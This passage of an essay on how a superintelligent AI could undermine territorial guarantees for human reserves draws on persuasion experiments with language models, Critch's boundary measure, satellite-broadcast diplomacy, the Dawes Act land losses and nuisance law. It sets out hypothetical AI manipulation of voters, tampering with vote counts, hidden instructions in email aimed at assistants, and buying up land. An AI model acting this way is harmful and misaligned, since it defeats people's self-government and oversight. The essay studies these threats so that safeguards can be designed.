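Instruments can measure changes in the sunlight, heat and air that reach a reserve, but information can change what people there decide without affecting any of those readings. Suppose a guarantee caps the AI's waste heat, and the reserve's parliament can vote to raise the cap. If the AI persuades the members, or the voters who elect them, it can release more heat without breaking any promise. It could get the limits on changing sunlight or releasing new chemicals relaxed in the same way. A guarantee that people can amend therefore protects them only as long as the AI does not steer their decisions.

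### Ways to steer a vote from outside

An AI that wanted a higher cap could broadcast films, news and songs that made the cap look old-fashioned. It could also talk to every voter separately and at the same time, which no human campaign can do.

Advice works more slowly. People who had received good advice from the AI about their illnesses, contracts and crops would probably ask it about the cap too. The AI might not need to answer to influence their views. If it had spent twenty years recommending crops and houses that do well in a warmer climate, many people would have little to lose from a higher cap.

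An AI that controls search and news can influence people without telling them anything false. Someone who looked up the cap might find ten accurate articles by human writers, eight of them in favour, because the AI chose the order of the results. The AI could also break into the reserve's computers to read members' private messages or alter the vote count.

Moravec expected influence of this kind from companies with no hostile aims. He predicted that robot companies competing for human customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and "manipulate them with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". He did not discuss how this would affect his main safeguard, the laws that human voters write for the companies. The companies could probably use the same methods to steer voters towards a tax cut.

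### What the persuasion experiments found

In most of these experiments, participants rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating ended up 10 points higher than the control group's, not that 10% of people changed sides.

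*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and had an average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

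Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

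The researchers judged 81% of all the claims accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups about 30% were inaccurate. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the claims more persuasive, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one that was not.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also tested AI persuasion around real elections, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. In an experiment with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), chatbots moved supporters of the opposing side by around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, reports that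 chatbots in the two studies often did better than television advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real campaigns.

Neither study compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and could win cash prizes.

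| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

None of the individual humans was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human.

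The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation very closely predicted the conversation's effect. Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from false ones.

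When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

AI conversations also change what people do. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The set-ups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, so an experiment that measures only opinions could miss an AI that is good at getting people to act.

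### Far more capable systems

The effects in these experiments fall far short of mind control. If the trend in the 2025 study continued, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would be only about 3 points more persuasive. Reply length is also limited, since 294 words already take more than a minute to read. A superintelligent AI would have to make each claim more persuasive, and nobody knows how much more persuasive a claim can be.

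The small gain from personalisation is weak evidence about how well a superintelligent AI could persuade people. The models in the 2025 study had at most a participant's opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. An AI that had advised the same person for twenty years would know far more. It could also choose the issue, the moment and the listener, all of which researchers assigned in the experiments. In a parliament where 45 of 100 members wanted a higher cap on heat, it would need to persuade only six others to create a majority.

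Repeated conversations could make up for the fading of their effects. Suppose an AI talked to someone about the same issue once a month, each conversation moved them 12 points, and 40% of the total shift survived until the next one. The shift would level off at 20 points just after each conversation and 8 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful.

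Outside a paid study, few people would sit through a fourteen-minute political argument every month. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice. The limit matters much less for an AI that people choose to consult every day. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about a trusted adviser than about a propaganda broadcaster, even though they tested something closer to a broadcaster.

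### When code counts as entry

Computer viruses, like engineered microbes, should count as entry in any quantity, because they can copy themselves and act after they arrive. Software that the AI plants inside the reserve is in effect its agent there. The ban on entry should therefore cover all digital intrusion, however small, rather than leaving it among the effects that a guarantee only limits.

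A physical border does little to stop influence by information. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged about a thousand uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, and someone probably brought the worm in on a USB stick. An intruder may also leave no code behind. If the AI used a stolen password to open a dam inside the reserve, it would be acting through a machine there, just as if it had sent in one of its own.

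Services that people ask for are harder to classify. A hospital in the reserve might send its scans to the AI's computers outside and act on the results, or install the AI's software without being able to inspect it. In either case the hospital has given permission, but only for a particular job. A workable rule would let the AI do that job and treat anything beyond it as entry.

A message can also act as a program if people in the reserve use simpler AI assistants. An email can contain hidden instructions that a human reader would ignore but an assistant would follow. Such an email should count as code when it makes a machine act against its owner's wishes.

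The main reason to treat speech differently is that people don't automatically act on what they read, the way a computer runs commands. That reason would disappear if an AI could find sentences that worked on people as reliably as commands work on a machine. An average shift of 13 points is far short of that reliability. But a guarantee meant to last for centuries needs a way to decide when talking to people becomes an intrusion.

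### Critch's measure of a boundary violation

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, tries to define a violation without relying on anyone's values. He treats a living system, which could be a cell, a person or a whole community, as something with an inside and a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. He divides the state of the world at time t into four parts:

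- **V**, the inside of the system, such as a person's thoughts
- **A**, the part of the boundary that the inside mostly controls, such as speech and movement
- **P**, the part that the surroundings mostly control, such as what the eyes and ears take in
- **E**, everything else

In an ideal case the surroundings affect the inside only through the boundary. Statisticians call such a separating layer a Markov blanket. Real boundaries leak, and Critch calls the inward leak infiltration:

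Infiltration = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

The letter I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. An observer who already knows everything about the inside and the boundary might predict the system's next step better by also learning the state of the outside world. Infiltration is the size of that improvement. Critch combines the values for all time steps, for example by averaging them.

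In one example, a village council votes yes or no every month. The AI outside the territory has a preferred result each time, which is equally likely to be yes or no. V is the council's opinion, P the letters it has received, A its recorded vote, and E includes the AI's preference.

| What happens | Infiltration per vote |
|---|---|
| The council decides from its own opinion and the letters it has read | 0 bits |
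| An implant in the voting machine always records the result the AI wants | 1 bit |
| The implant does so in one vote out of ten, at random | 0.05 bits |
| The AI sends whichever letter will make the council vote its way, and it always works | 0 bits |

In the third case, the recorded vote differs from the council's own choice 5% of the time. Someone who does not know the AI's preference has 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the vote, and someone who does know it has 0.235 bits on average. The infiltration is the difference, about 0.05 bits.

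The measure handles the implant well but gives the letter a score of zero, even though the letter controls the council just as completely. The letter arrives through P, and the formula assumes that the observer has already read it. Without P, the formula would count the letter, but it would also count an honest flood warning that changed the council's vote, and every ordinary conversation with an outsider.

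Critch does not regard every crossing as a violation. His example is two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA, each following its own way of making decisions. By that standard, a letter is harmless if the council takes it in and weighs it in its usual way. But an AI that could predict how the council weighs letters could search for one that would lead to the decision it wanted. Whether a message is manipulation or a warning depends on how the speaker chose it, including whether it would have sent the same message if the facts had been different. People in the reserve cannot observe that, so a clause against manipulation would not be an outcome term.

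The infiltration measure also fails in the implant example if the AI always wants a yes vote. An observer would then learn nothing new from the AI's preference, so infiltration would be zero even though the AI decided every vote. A better test would be to ask how the vote would change if the AI wanted something else, which is a causal question that passive counting cannot answer.

A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post that explains Critch's idea in simpler terms, raised a related objection. The reader argued that sealing every hidden route does not help much if the senses are open to attack. If a superintelligent AI did not make its messages safe, the only responsible course might be to "go completely blind for a very long time".

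### The dispute over satellite television

Governments faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s. A television satellite 35,800 km above the equator stays over the same point on Earth and can broadcast directly to small dishes on people's homes. A foreign broadcaster could therefore reach viewers without using any station or cable that their own government controlled.

On 8 August 1972 the Soviet foreign minister asked the United Nations to prepare a treaty on satellite broadcasting, according to the UN General Assembly's *Preparation of an International Convention on Principles Governing the Use by States* (1972). That November the UN General Assembly (1972) voted 102 to 1 to draw up principles, with the United States opposed. In a mid-1970s conversation described in the US State Department's *Telegram 599 From the Mission to the United Nations*, a Soviet official named Kolossov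 said his government feared abuse of broadcasting satellites. Countries had long used foreign radio as a weapon, and Kolossov said that jamming satellite broadcasts would be very expensive and difficult.

The Soviet government also censored its own citizens' news, so its motives were easy to doubt. But the worry went well beyond communist countries. A 1982 United Nations committee report lists Brazil, Egypt, India and Indonesia among the sponsors of a draft resolution. Hagelin wrote at the time, in *Prior Consent or the Free Flow of Information*, that the American position was at odds with that of most countries, including some with fairly open media. The United States insisted that every state and person had an absolute right to broadcast across borders, while most others wanted the receiving state to agree first.

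After ten years of talks, the majority pushed through UN General Assembly resolution 37/92, *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982). A state that plans a satellite television service for another country must notify that country and consult it if asked, and may start the service only after that and on the basis of agreements. The opening principle requires respect for non-intervention and for everyone's right to "seek, receive and impart information", without ranking the two. Signals that unavoidably spill over a border fall only under the technical rules of the International Telecommunication Union.

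The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA, 1982) records 107 votes for the resolution, 13 against and 13 abstentions. *Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) notes that Western states voted against it. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the opponents included countries with the technology to broadcast. In the 1990s satellite television spread across much of the world, largely without such agreements. Iran tried to stop it by banning private dishes, but many households kept theirs.

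A territorial guarantee could repeat the arrangement with one improvement: the owner of the transmitters would have agreed to the rule. The drafters would still have to decide who gives consent. Under resolution 37/92, governments consented on behalf of their viewers, and a government could refuse simply to keep criticism out. The case for the free flow of information is weaker when the speaker is a superintelligent AI, but listeners still have a right to receive information. People in a reserve may want to hear the AI, and a ruler who forbids it may be protecting only himself.

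The exception for spillover would also need to be narrower. An AI that served human customers next to a regional reserve could reach the people inside without addressing them. Encryption would solve most of this problem, because only the intended recipients could decode each broadcast.

### Closing the channel, filtering it or setting rules

Soviet viewers could guess what an American broadcaster wanted, and American broadcasters often misjudged Soviet viewers. Any arrangement is hardest to make work when the speaker can predict its listeners far better than they can predict it.

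**Closing the channel** holds up best against such a speaker, because an AI that may not send messages cannot use its skill with words. But people would give up a great deal, including new medicines and scientific discoveries, and the AI could not warn them of an epidemic or an approaching asteroid. An exception for emergencies would let the AI decide what counts as one, and the AI could time even a true warning to its own advantage.

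A planetary reserve could cut off communication with the AI fairly cleanly. In a regional reserve, people have relatives outside who may talk to the AI every day, so they would hear its arguments by telephone from people they trust. Stopping that would mean cutting the reserve off from the rest of humanity. The AI could also influence people through what they see it do, such as lighting up the Moon.

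**Filtering** keeps the medicines, but somebody has to do it. Human reviewers can test whether a drug works, but they cannot reliably judge what an essay will do to a million readers. They are also readers, and there are few enough of them that the AI could study them closely. If the government runs the filter, it gains control over what its citizens know. If another AI runs it, that AI has to be about as capable as the first, and people have the same reasons not to trust it.

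A filter is easier to run if it admits only answers that people can test. Computers can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a clinical trial can test a drug, though it could miss a side effect that appears only after decades. A narrow format also limits what the AI can do. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 294-word reply holds about 1,700 bits, and the AI can choose among an enormous number of such replies. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, and the people who wrote the question can prepare for both results. They would still have to choose their questions carefully, because a single yes or no can be enough to start a war.

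**Open communication under rules** gives people the most benefit but protects them the least. Disclosure, the rule usually suggested first, did not prevent persuasion in the *Nature* study, where participants knew they were talking to an AI with an agenda and changed their minds anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that labels have not been found to make AI-written messages less persuasive. A ban on false statements would not help much either, because an AI could still influence people by choosing which true statements to make.

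Consent is a better principle, but people can't easily provide all the support it needs. Critch points to the Belmont Report, the American ethics code for research on human subjects, as a model for how a powerful non-human institution should treat people. Informed consent works in medicine partly because a patient can ask another doctor, but nobody inside the reserve could give an equally competent second opinion on the AI's advice. Having an AI advocate for each side of a debate would not solve this if the same AI supplied both, because it could control which one argued better.

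The experiments support a speed limit. Holding the AI to human length and pace removed its advantage over coached debaters, and people inside could check that rule with a clock. But the AI could still argue as well as a champion debater in every home at once, and a more capable system might keep an advantage even at human length and pace. A ban on collecting data about people in the reserve would make the AI's predictions about them worse, although it could still learn a lot from people outside.

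To help protect the guarantee itself, the reserve could require two votes, at least a year apart, to change any clause, with the AI silent on the matter in between. The AI's effect on opinions fell by 85% within about ten months, so a passing enthusiasm would probably fade before the second vote. The influence of decades of trusted advice would last, and only a narrow channel offers much protection against it.

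## Loss of territory through trade

A persuasive AI could talk people into selling their land, but people also sell because the price is good or they need the money. Either way, the AI can buy up a reserve without breaking a promise to stay out, because the border moves with each sale.

People can also lose the benefit of land they still own. Outsiders may buy up the food and power it produces, or residents may come to depend on goods that only the AI sells.

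### Outbidding people for land and energy

An AI that wants more electricity will pay for it. Once power pays better than crops, landowners put up solar panels. Less land grows food, so food prices rise, and people who own no land can no longer afford to eat.

In Critch and Tsimerman's farmland scenario, which ends in mass starvation, robots hold legal rights by 2030, earn their own money and soon outnumber humans among both customers and voters. Humans protest, but they have neither the money to outbid the robots nor the votes to restrain them.

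The scenario gives no prices, but at today's prices a hectare of solar panels already brings in more than a hectare of wheat. By an original calculation from round figures, a hectare of good farmland yields about 8 tonnes of wheat a year, worth about $1,800. Panels on the same hectare generate about 1,000 megawatt-hours a year, worth $30,000 at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most farmland still grows food because much of that $30,000 pays for the panels, and because people need only so much electricity. A superintelligent AI could remove both limits, since robots could make panels cheaply and the AI could use almost any amount of power.

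Wheat would then have to earn $30,000 a hectare for farmers to keep growing it, so its price would rise about 17-fold, from $220 a tonne to $3,750. A person who ate nothing else would need about 250 kg a year, which costs $55 now and would cost about $940. Roughly 800 million people live on less than about $1,100 a year.

The AI would use desert before farmland. The Sahara gets more sun than most farms, and panels across the whole desert could supply at least 100 TW, five times what humanity uses. But an economy that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled it every year would need more than that in two or three years.

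A ban on entry would not protect the fields inside a regional reserve, because residents could cover them with solar panels and sell the power to the AI through a cable without any machine crossing the border. A cap on the AI's waste heat would not help much either, because panels add little heat when they cover dark cropland.

### Whether trade protects the weaker side

The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, gives economists a standard reason to expect that a weak country can live beside a strong one. It holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

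| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Work to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Work to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is faster at making both, but its advantage is greater for buns, so it makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and each country has what it wanted. Sylvania saves five hours and Freedonia saves one, so the weaker country gains more, but the stronger one still has a reason to trade.

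Yudkowsky objects that the calculation assumes Sylvania will continue to exist. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if Freedonia could save two hours by farming Sylvania's land itself, it would rather have the land than the trading partner. He argues that Europeans in the Americas were in this position, because Native Americans' work was not necessarily worth more to them than the land. He also points out that after cars arrived, a horse's work was no longer always worth the cost of its hay, and many horses were sent to glue factories.

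The same problem arises with wages, even if nobody takes anything by force. Suppose that in an hour an AI chip can either do $100 worth of research or control a robot that makes ten repairs, while a person can make one repair. The most the AI will pay that person is $10 an hour, the value of the research it would give up by making the repair itself.

| | Chips are scarce | The AI can build chips at will |
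|---|---|---|
| Value of one more hour of chip time | $100 | $1 |
| Cost to the AI of one repair | $10 | $0.10 |
| Highest hourly wage for a person | $10 | $0.10 |

If the AI can add chips without limit, it will build them until one more hour of computing is worth only what it costs, which is about $1 for a $30,000 chip that lasts five years. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but that work now earns only 10 cents an hour. Working ten hours every day of the year would earn $365. That buys plenty of wheat at today's price, but less than half of a bare diet at the price in the solar-panel example.

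The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people may always have well-paid jobs, but he accepts that this depends on something limiting the amount of AI without limiting humans. Examples are a shortage of computing power or legal restrictions on the energy and land that data centres use. A cap on the AI's heat on Earth would be a limit of this kind, but it would not restrict computers in space.

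*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) lists three ways people differ from horses. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, while an AI might replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists, which leaves people room to specialise. People can also use new technology, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. And people own the AIs, so they will spend part of the profits on things other people make.

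Tabarrok's point about ownership does not apply to a territorial guarantee, which presupposes an AI that makes its own promises and spends its income on its own goals. His point about uneven skills is sound, but it shows only that people would still have something to sell. He acknowledges that wages can fall if the prices of what people make fall faster than their productivity rises.

Each side of this dispute is right under different conditions. Trade supports the residents of a reserve if AI labour stays scarce, if the AI wants something that only humans can supply, or if residents securely own the land and energy they live on without having to earn them. Yudkowsky is right if the AI can copy its workers cheaply, wants the same land and sunlight that people need, and can bid for them in an open market.

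The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would generate about 23 kilowatts, enough to run some 20 of today's AI chips day and night. In an open market, people without land of their own would keep their share only if their work was worth more than the work of those chips, or if somebody else paid for it.

A ban on robots entering the territory protects some wages, because residents still have to nurse, teach, cook and build for one another and can pay each other decently for it. Their pay would buy a haircut as easily as before, but bread would be harder to afford if the AI was bidding for the wheat fields.

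### Selling title piece by piece

Each seller receives the full price of a plot, while everyone who stays shares the damage. The reserve shrinks, the school loses pupils, and a road may now run through someone else's property. As neighbours leave, staying becomes less attractive, so the remaining owners are more likely to sell. If the reserve loses 1% of its remaining land each year, 37% is left after a century, or 13% if it loses 2% a year.

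Native American land in the United States shrank by an average of 2.2% a year between 1887 and 1934. Before then, most tribes held their reservations in common. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the president divide a reservation into private plots, usually 40 to 160 acres. Some supporters believed private property would turn Native Americans into farmers like their white neighbours. Others wanted land for settlers, railways and mines.

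As a safeguard, the Act had the government hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and owed no tax on it. But Congress began to weaken the trust after only 15 years, with a 1902 law that let heirs sell inherited plots. The Burke Act of 1906 let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged "competent", even without that person's agreement. Laws of 1907 and 1908 allowed the sale of land whose owners or heirs he judged not competent.

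Native American land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. *Indians in America*, a newspaper article of July 1934, puts the remaining land at 47 million acres, of which 20 million were desert or semi-desert, and the reference publisher EBSCO puts it at 52 million. The loss was therefore between 86 and 91 million acres, or nearly two thirds of the land.

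Individual owners sold only part of this. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* breaks down the land that the government declared "surplus" once each family had its plot, and counts the sales that officials supervised. The last row of the table is the foundation's total for lost plots, 27 million acres, minus those sales.

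| How the land left Native ownership | Million acres | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Tribes ceded it as "surplus" | 38 | The government, in talks with tribes |
| Settlers claimed "surplus" land inside reservations | 22 | The government |
| Supervised sales of inherited plots | 2.4 | Heirs or officials |
| Supervised sales of other plots | 1.3 | Owners, with official approval |
| Losses after owners received full title | About 23 | Owners, lenders and tax collectors |

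The government chose which land counted as surplus, often the most productive land, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could dispose of tribal land without the tribe's consent. The tribes therefore did not freely sell the 60 million acres of surplus land in any ordinary sense. At most 27 million acres, 30% of the loss, passed through individual owners in a way that might resemble voluntary trade.

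Much of that 30% was not voluntary either. *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) studies fee patents, which gave owners full title and so made their land taxable and open to sale. The Bureau of Indian Affairs issued more than 32,000 of them between 1906 and 1920, covering 4.2 million acres. It issued about 10,000 of these without the owners' consent, covering about 1.3 million acres if the plots were of average size. In 1917 the bureau stopped asking whether people of half or less Native ancestry could manage their affairs, and announced that all of them would receive full title.

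Full title often led to a sale within a few years. Owners mortgaged the land to pay the new taxes, then sold it or lost it when they fell behind. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah, who had sold her land to pay taxes and debts, said in 1928, "I took the patent but I didn't want to take it". In 1908 the bureau found that 60% of the people to whom it had given full title had already lost their land. Some officials also committed fraud. At the Otoe Agency, a clerk and the superintendent worked with a land dealer to induce two dozen people to apply for full title, and charged them for the paperwork. Nobody has a reliable total for fraud or for sales by people who had no other way to buy food.

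Three members of the Coeur d'Alene tribe, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their patents and would not pay the taxes. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not end an owner's tax exemption without consent. But the bureau then treated anyone who had accepted a patent and mortgaged or sold the land as having consented, so the ruling did little for people like Tsomah. A territorial guarantee could avoid this dispute by counting only a written application as consent.

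The comparison with an AI is limited because the United States government was the trustee of the land, wrote the laws about it and answered to voters who wanted it. An AI that could only make offers could not declare land surplus or impose a tax, but it could lend money. Debt alone can force an owner with secure title to sell, so a ban on selling land would also have to stop creditors from seizing it.

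### Imports that the AI can withdraw

A reserve can lose control of its future without losing any land. Suppose the AI sells fertiliser, medicines and machine parts for less than it costs to make them inside. Local factories close, and the people who knew how to run them retire. A generation later the AI raises its prices, or drops a product because so few customers want it. This breaks no promise, because the AI promised only to stay out of the reserve.

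Nitrogen fertiliser shows how serious this could be, since roughly half of humanity eats food grown with the synthetic kind. A new ammonia plant takes about three years to build, even with experienced suppliers. A reserve that had stored enough fertiliser for one season would use it up long before its own plant opened. If the AI then offered a new supply in return for a lease on some land, the government would probably agree.

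Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. If AI took over the work, they argue, companies and governments could neglect people without harming themselves.

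Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials, or markets stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. People might then struggle to buy necessities even while entertainment and mood-altering drugs are cheap.

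A reserve that machines may not enter is safer than the societies in this argument because its government still needs its people. But if the AI paid the government enough for leases or power exports, it could fund its police and offices without taxing anyone, and it would have less reason to listen when residents objected to the next lease. Sending the AI's payments directly to residents would keep the government dependent on their taxes.

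Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and this has often changed how technology developed. He expects serious conflict over AI to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people will act on what they expect.

The history of allotment partly supports Jedlička, because protest produced the 1923 ruling and criticism helped to end the policy in 1934. But the policy had lasted 47 years by then, and most of the land was gone. Even resistance that succeeded within seven years would be too slow against a machine economy that doubled every year, because that economy would have grown 128-fold by then. His argument is more useful before a guarantee exists, when public alarm could still shape its terms.

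### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to ban the sale of land to outsiders. Allotment also provides evidence of the economic losses this causes, because Congress froze the remaining trust plots in 1934, and many of them lie beside plots with full title. In *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020) used satellite images to compare neighbouring plots within areas two miles across. In the latest version, Dippel and colleagues find that plots with full title are 13% more likely to have buildings and have 35% more land in cultivation. They estimate that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre.

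Owners of trust land struggle to borrow because they cannot offer it to a bank as security. They also cannot easily buy out relatives, and each generation of heirs inherits undivided shares, until tens or even hundreds of people have to agree before anyone can plough. VoxEU describes two neighbouring plots of identical quality on the Northern Cheyenne reservation in Montana. A family farms the one with full title, while the trust plot lies fallow among abandoned cars.

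These satellite figures measure how productively people use the land, but they don't show who owns it. Some of the well-farmed plots may belong to outsiders who bought them cheaply, in which case the gain went to the buyers. Land that tribes own in common also did better than frozen private plots. Since 1974, buildings have spread on this common land about as fast as on land with full title.

A reserve could therefore own its land in common and lease it to residents, or let them trade plots among themselves. Mexico's 1992 land reform began this way, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2023). Farmers could at first sell only within their community, and could sell to outsiders after they had used the land productively. A reserve would have to keep the ban on sales to outsiders. Its own bank could accept land as security and resell it only to residents. Residents would still be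 unable to sell at the price the AI would offer, which could be a great deal of money for someone who wanted to move away.

The 1887 safeguard failed because the government that set it up could also remove it. The AI should therefore promise never to hold land in the reserve, even if someone offers it. Inspectors could check this promise against a land register, though they would also have to look for human owners who secretly act for the AI.

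**Caps on foreign ownership** cost residents less, because some of them can still sell at the AI's price. Only those who sell before the cap is reached get that price, which encourages a rush to sell. If the cap limits only area, an AI allowed to own 10% of a reserve might choose the 10% with the best soil and the only river, so each type of land would need its own cap.

**Reserved energy** would guarantee each resident a supply that the AI could not buy. Humanity uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, which takes roughly 210 square metres of solar farm to produce. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, each resident would give up about $630 a year by keeping this energy instead of selling it. Food takes far more land, and keeping 0.2 hectares per person as cropland instead of solar farm would mean giving up as much as $6,000 each a year, before subtracting the cost of panels. Residents must not be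 able to sell their shares individually, or the poorest would sell first, as the poorest allotment holders did.

Minimum stocks protect against a sudden stop in trade. A year's wheat for 10 million people would weigh 2.5 million tonnes and cost about $550 million at today's prices, or $55 each, plus storage. But a stock helps only if it lasts until local production can restart. Medicines expire and skills fade, so the territory would have to keep some factories running and pay more for their products than the AI would charge. A small territory could not afford this for everything, so it would have to choose the goods that people cannot live without for a few years.

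**A ban on trade** would prevent the AI from buying land and keep residents from depending on its goods, but residents would lose the most from it. In Yudkowsky's example, a ban makes Sylvania work five extra hours and Freedonia only one, and the gap would be far wider if the imports included cures for diseases. A ban would also remove one of the AI's reasons to keep the peace.

A reserve that covered a whole planet could enforce a ban on trade with the AI at its spaceports. A reserve that covered only a region would need its human neighbours to cooperate, because they could resell the AI's goods across the border or buy land in the reserve for the AI. If the reserve kept importing food from those neighbours, its people would also pay more for food whenever the AI bought up the neighbours' farmland.

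## How human law treats harm that crosses a border

An AI's promise to cap heat or ban land sales would be new, but people have argued for centuries over smoke, shade and water from neighbouring land. Courts first protected land against intruders. They then had to deal with neighbours who could ruin a farm without entering it, and to decide how much damage an owner should put up with. States later had the same argument on a larger scale.

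### Trespass and nuisance

English and American law gives landowners two main claims against outsiders. Trespass protects the right to keep others out, so a person who walks across a field commits it even if the grass is unharmed. Nuisance protects the use and enjoyment of land against things like smells, noise and smoke. To win a nuisance claim, the owner must show substantial harm, and judges usually weigh that harm against the usefulness of the neighbour's activity. A ban on entry works like trespass law, and a ban on effects like nuisance law.

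Drifting particles fall between trespass and nuisance. In the early 1950s an aluminium plant near Troutdale, Oregon, released about 360 kg of fluoride compounds a day, as gas and as particles too small to see. Some of them settled on a couple's ranch and poisoned the grass, the water and the cattle. The company argued that invisible particles could at most be a nuisance. The distinction mattered because owners had six years to sue for trespass and only two for nuisance, and the damage went back more than four years.

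The Supreme Court of Oregon decided for the ranchers in *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co* (1959). Earlier courts had treated shotgun pellets, drops of molten lead and shock waves from blasting as trespass, and the judges saw no reason to make the size of the object decisive. They defined trespass as any intrusion on the owner's exclusive possession, "by visible or invisible pieces of matter or by energy". The couple kept their full award of $91,500. The company had wanted a finding that its fume collectors were the most efficient in the American industry, but the court held that this was irrelevant because the intrusion was a trespass even if the company was not at fault at all.

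The judges also had to limit the rule. They wrote that a grain of sand or some diffused light would not ordinarily count as trespass, but a magnifying glass that set fire to something next door could. The court admitted that once trespass by particles required a threshold, the two claims "come very close to merging". In 1985 the supreme court of neighbouring Washington made the threshold explicit in a case about arsenic and cadmium from a copper smelter. It required actual and substantial damage, since otherwise every landowner within a hundred miles of a factory could sue.

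A guarantee needs limits on drifting molecules for the same reason. Under the Oregon ruling, good filters are no defence once the limit is exceeded. The ruling would also let people treat waste heat as an intrusion, because heat is energy. A sunshade is different because it sends nothing across the border.

### Shade from next door

In the late 1950s the Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach began building a 14-storey tower 6 metres from its boundary with another hotel, the Eden Roc. On winter afternoons the tower's shadow would cover the Eden Roc's pool and sunbathing areas. A trial judge halted construction on the principle that nobody may use their property to injure others.

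The District Court of Appeal of Florida reversed the order in *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959). It read the principle as protecting only a neighbour's legal rights, and American law recognised no general right to light across someone else's land. An owner could therefore put up a useful building whatever shadow it cast, even if spite was part of the motive. People who wanted sunny beaches could ask the city to change its zoning rules.

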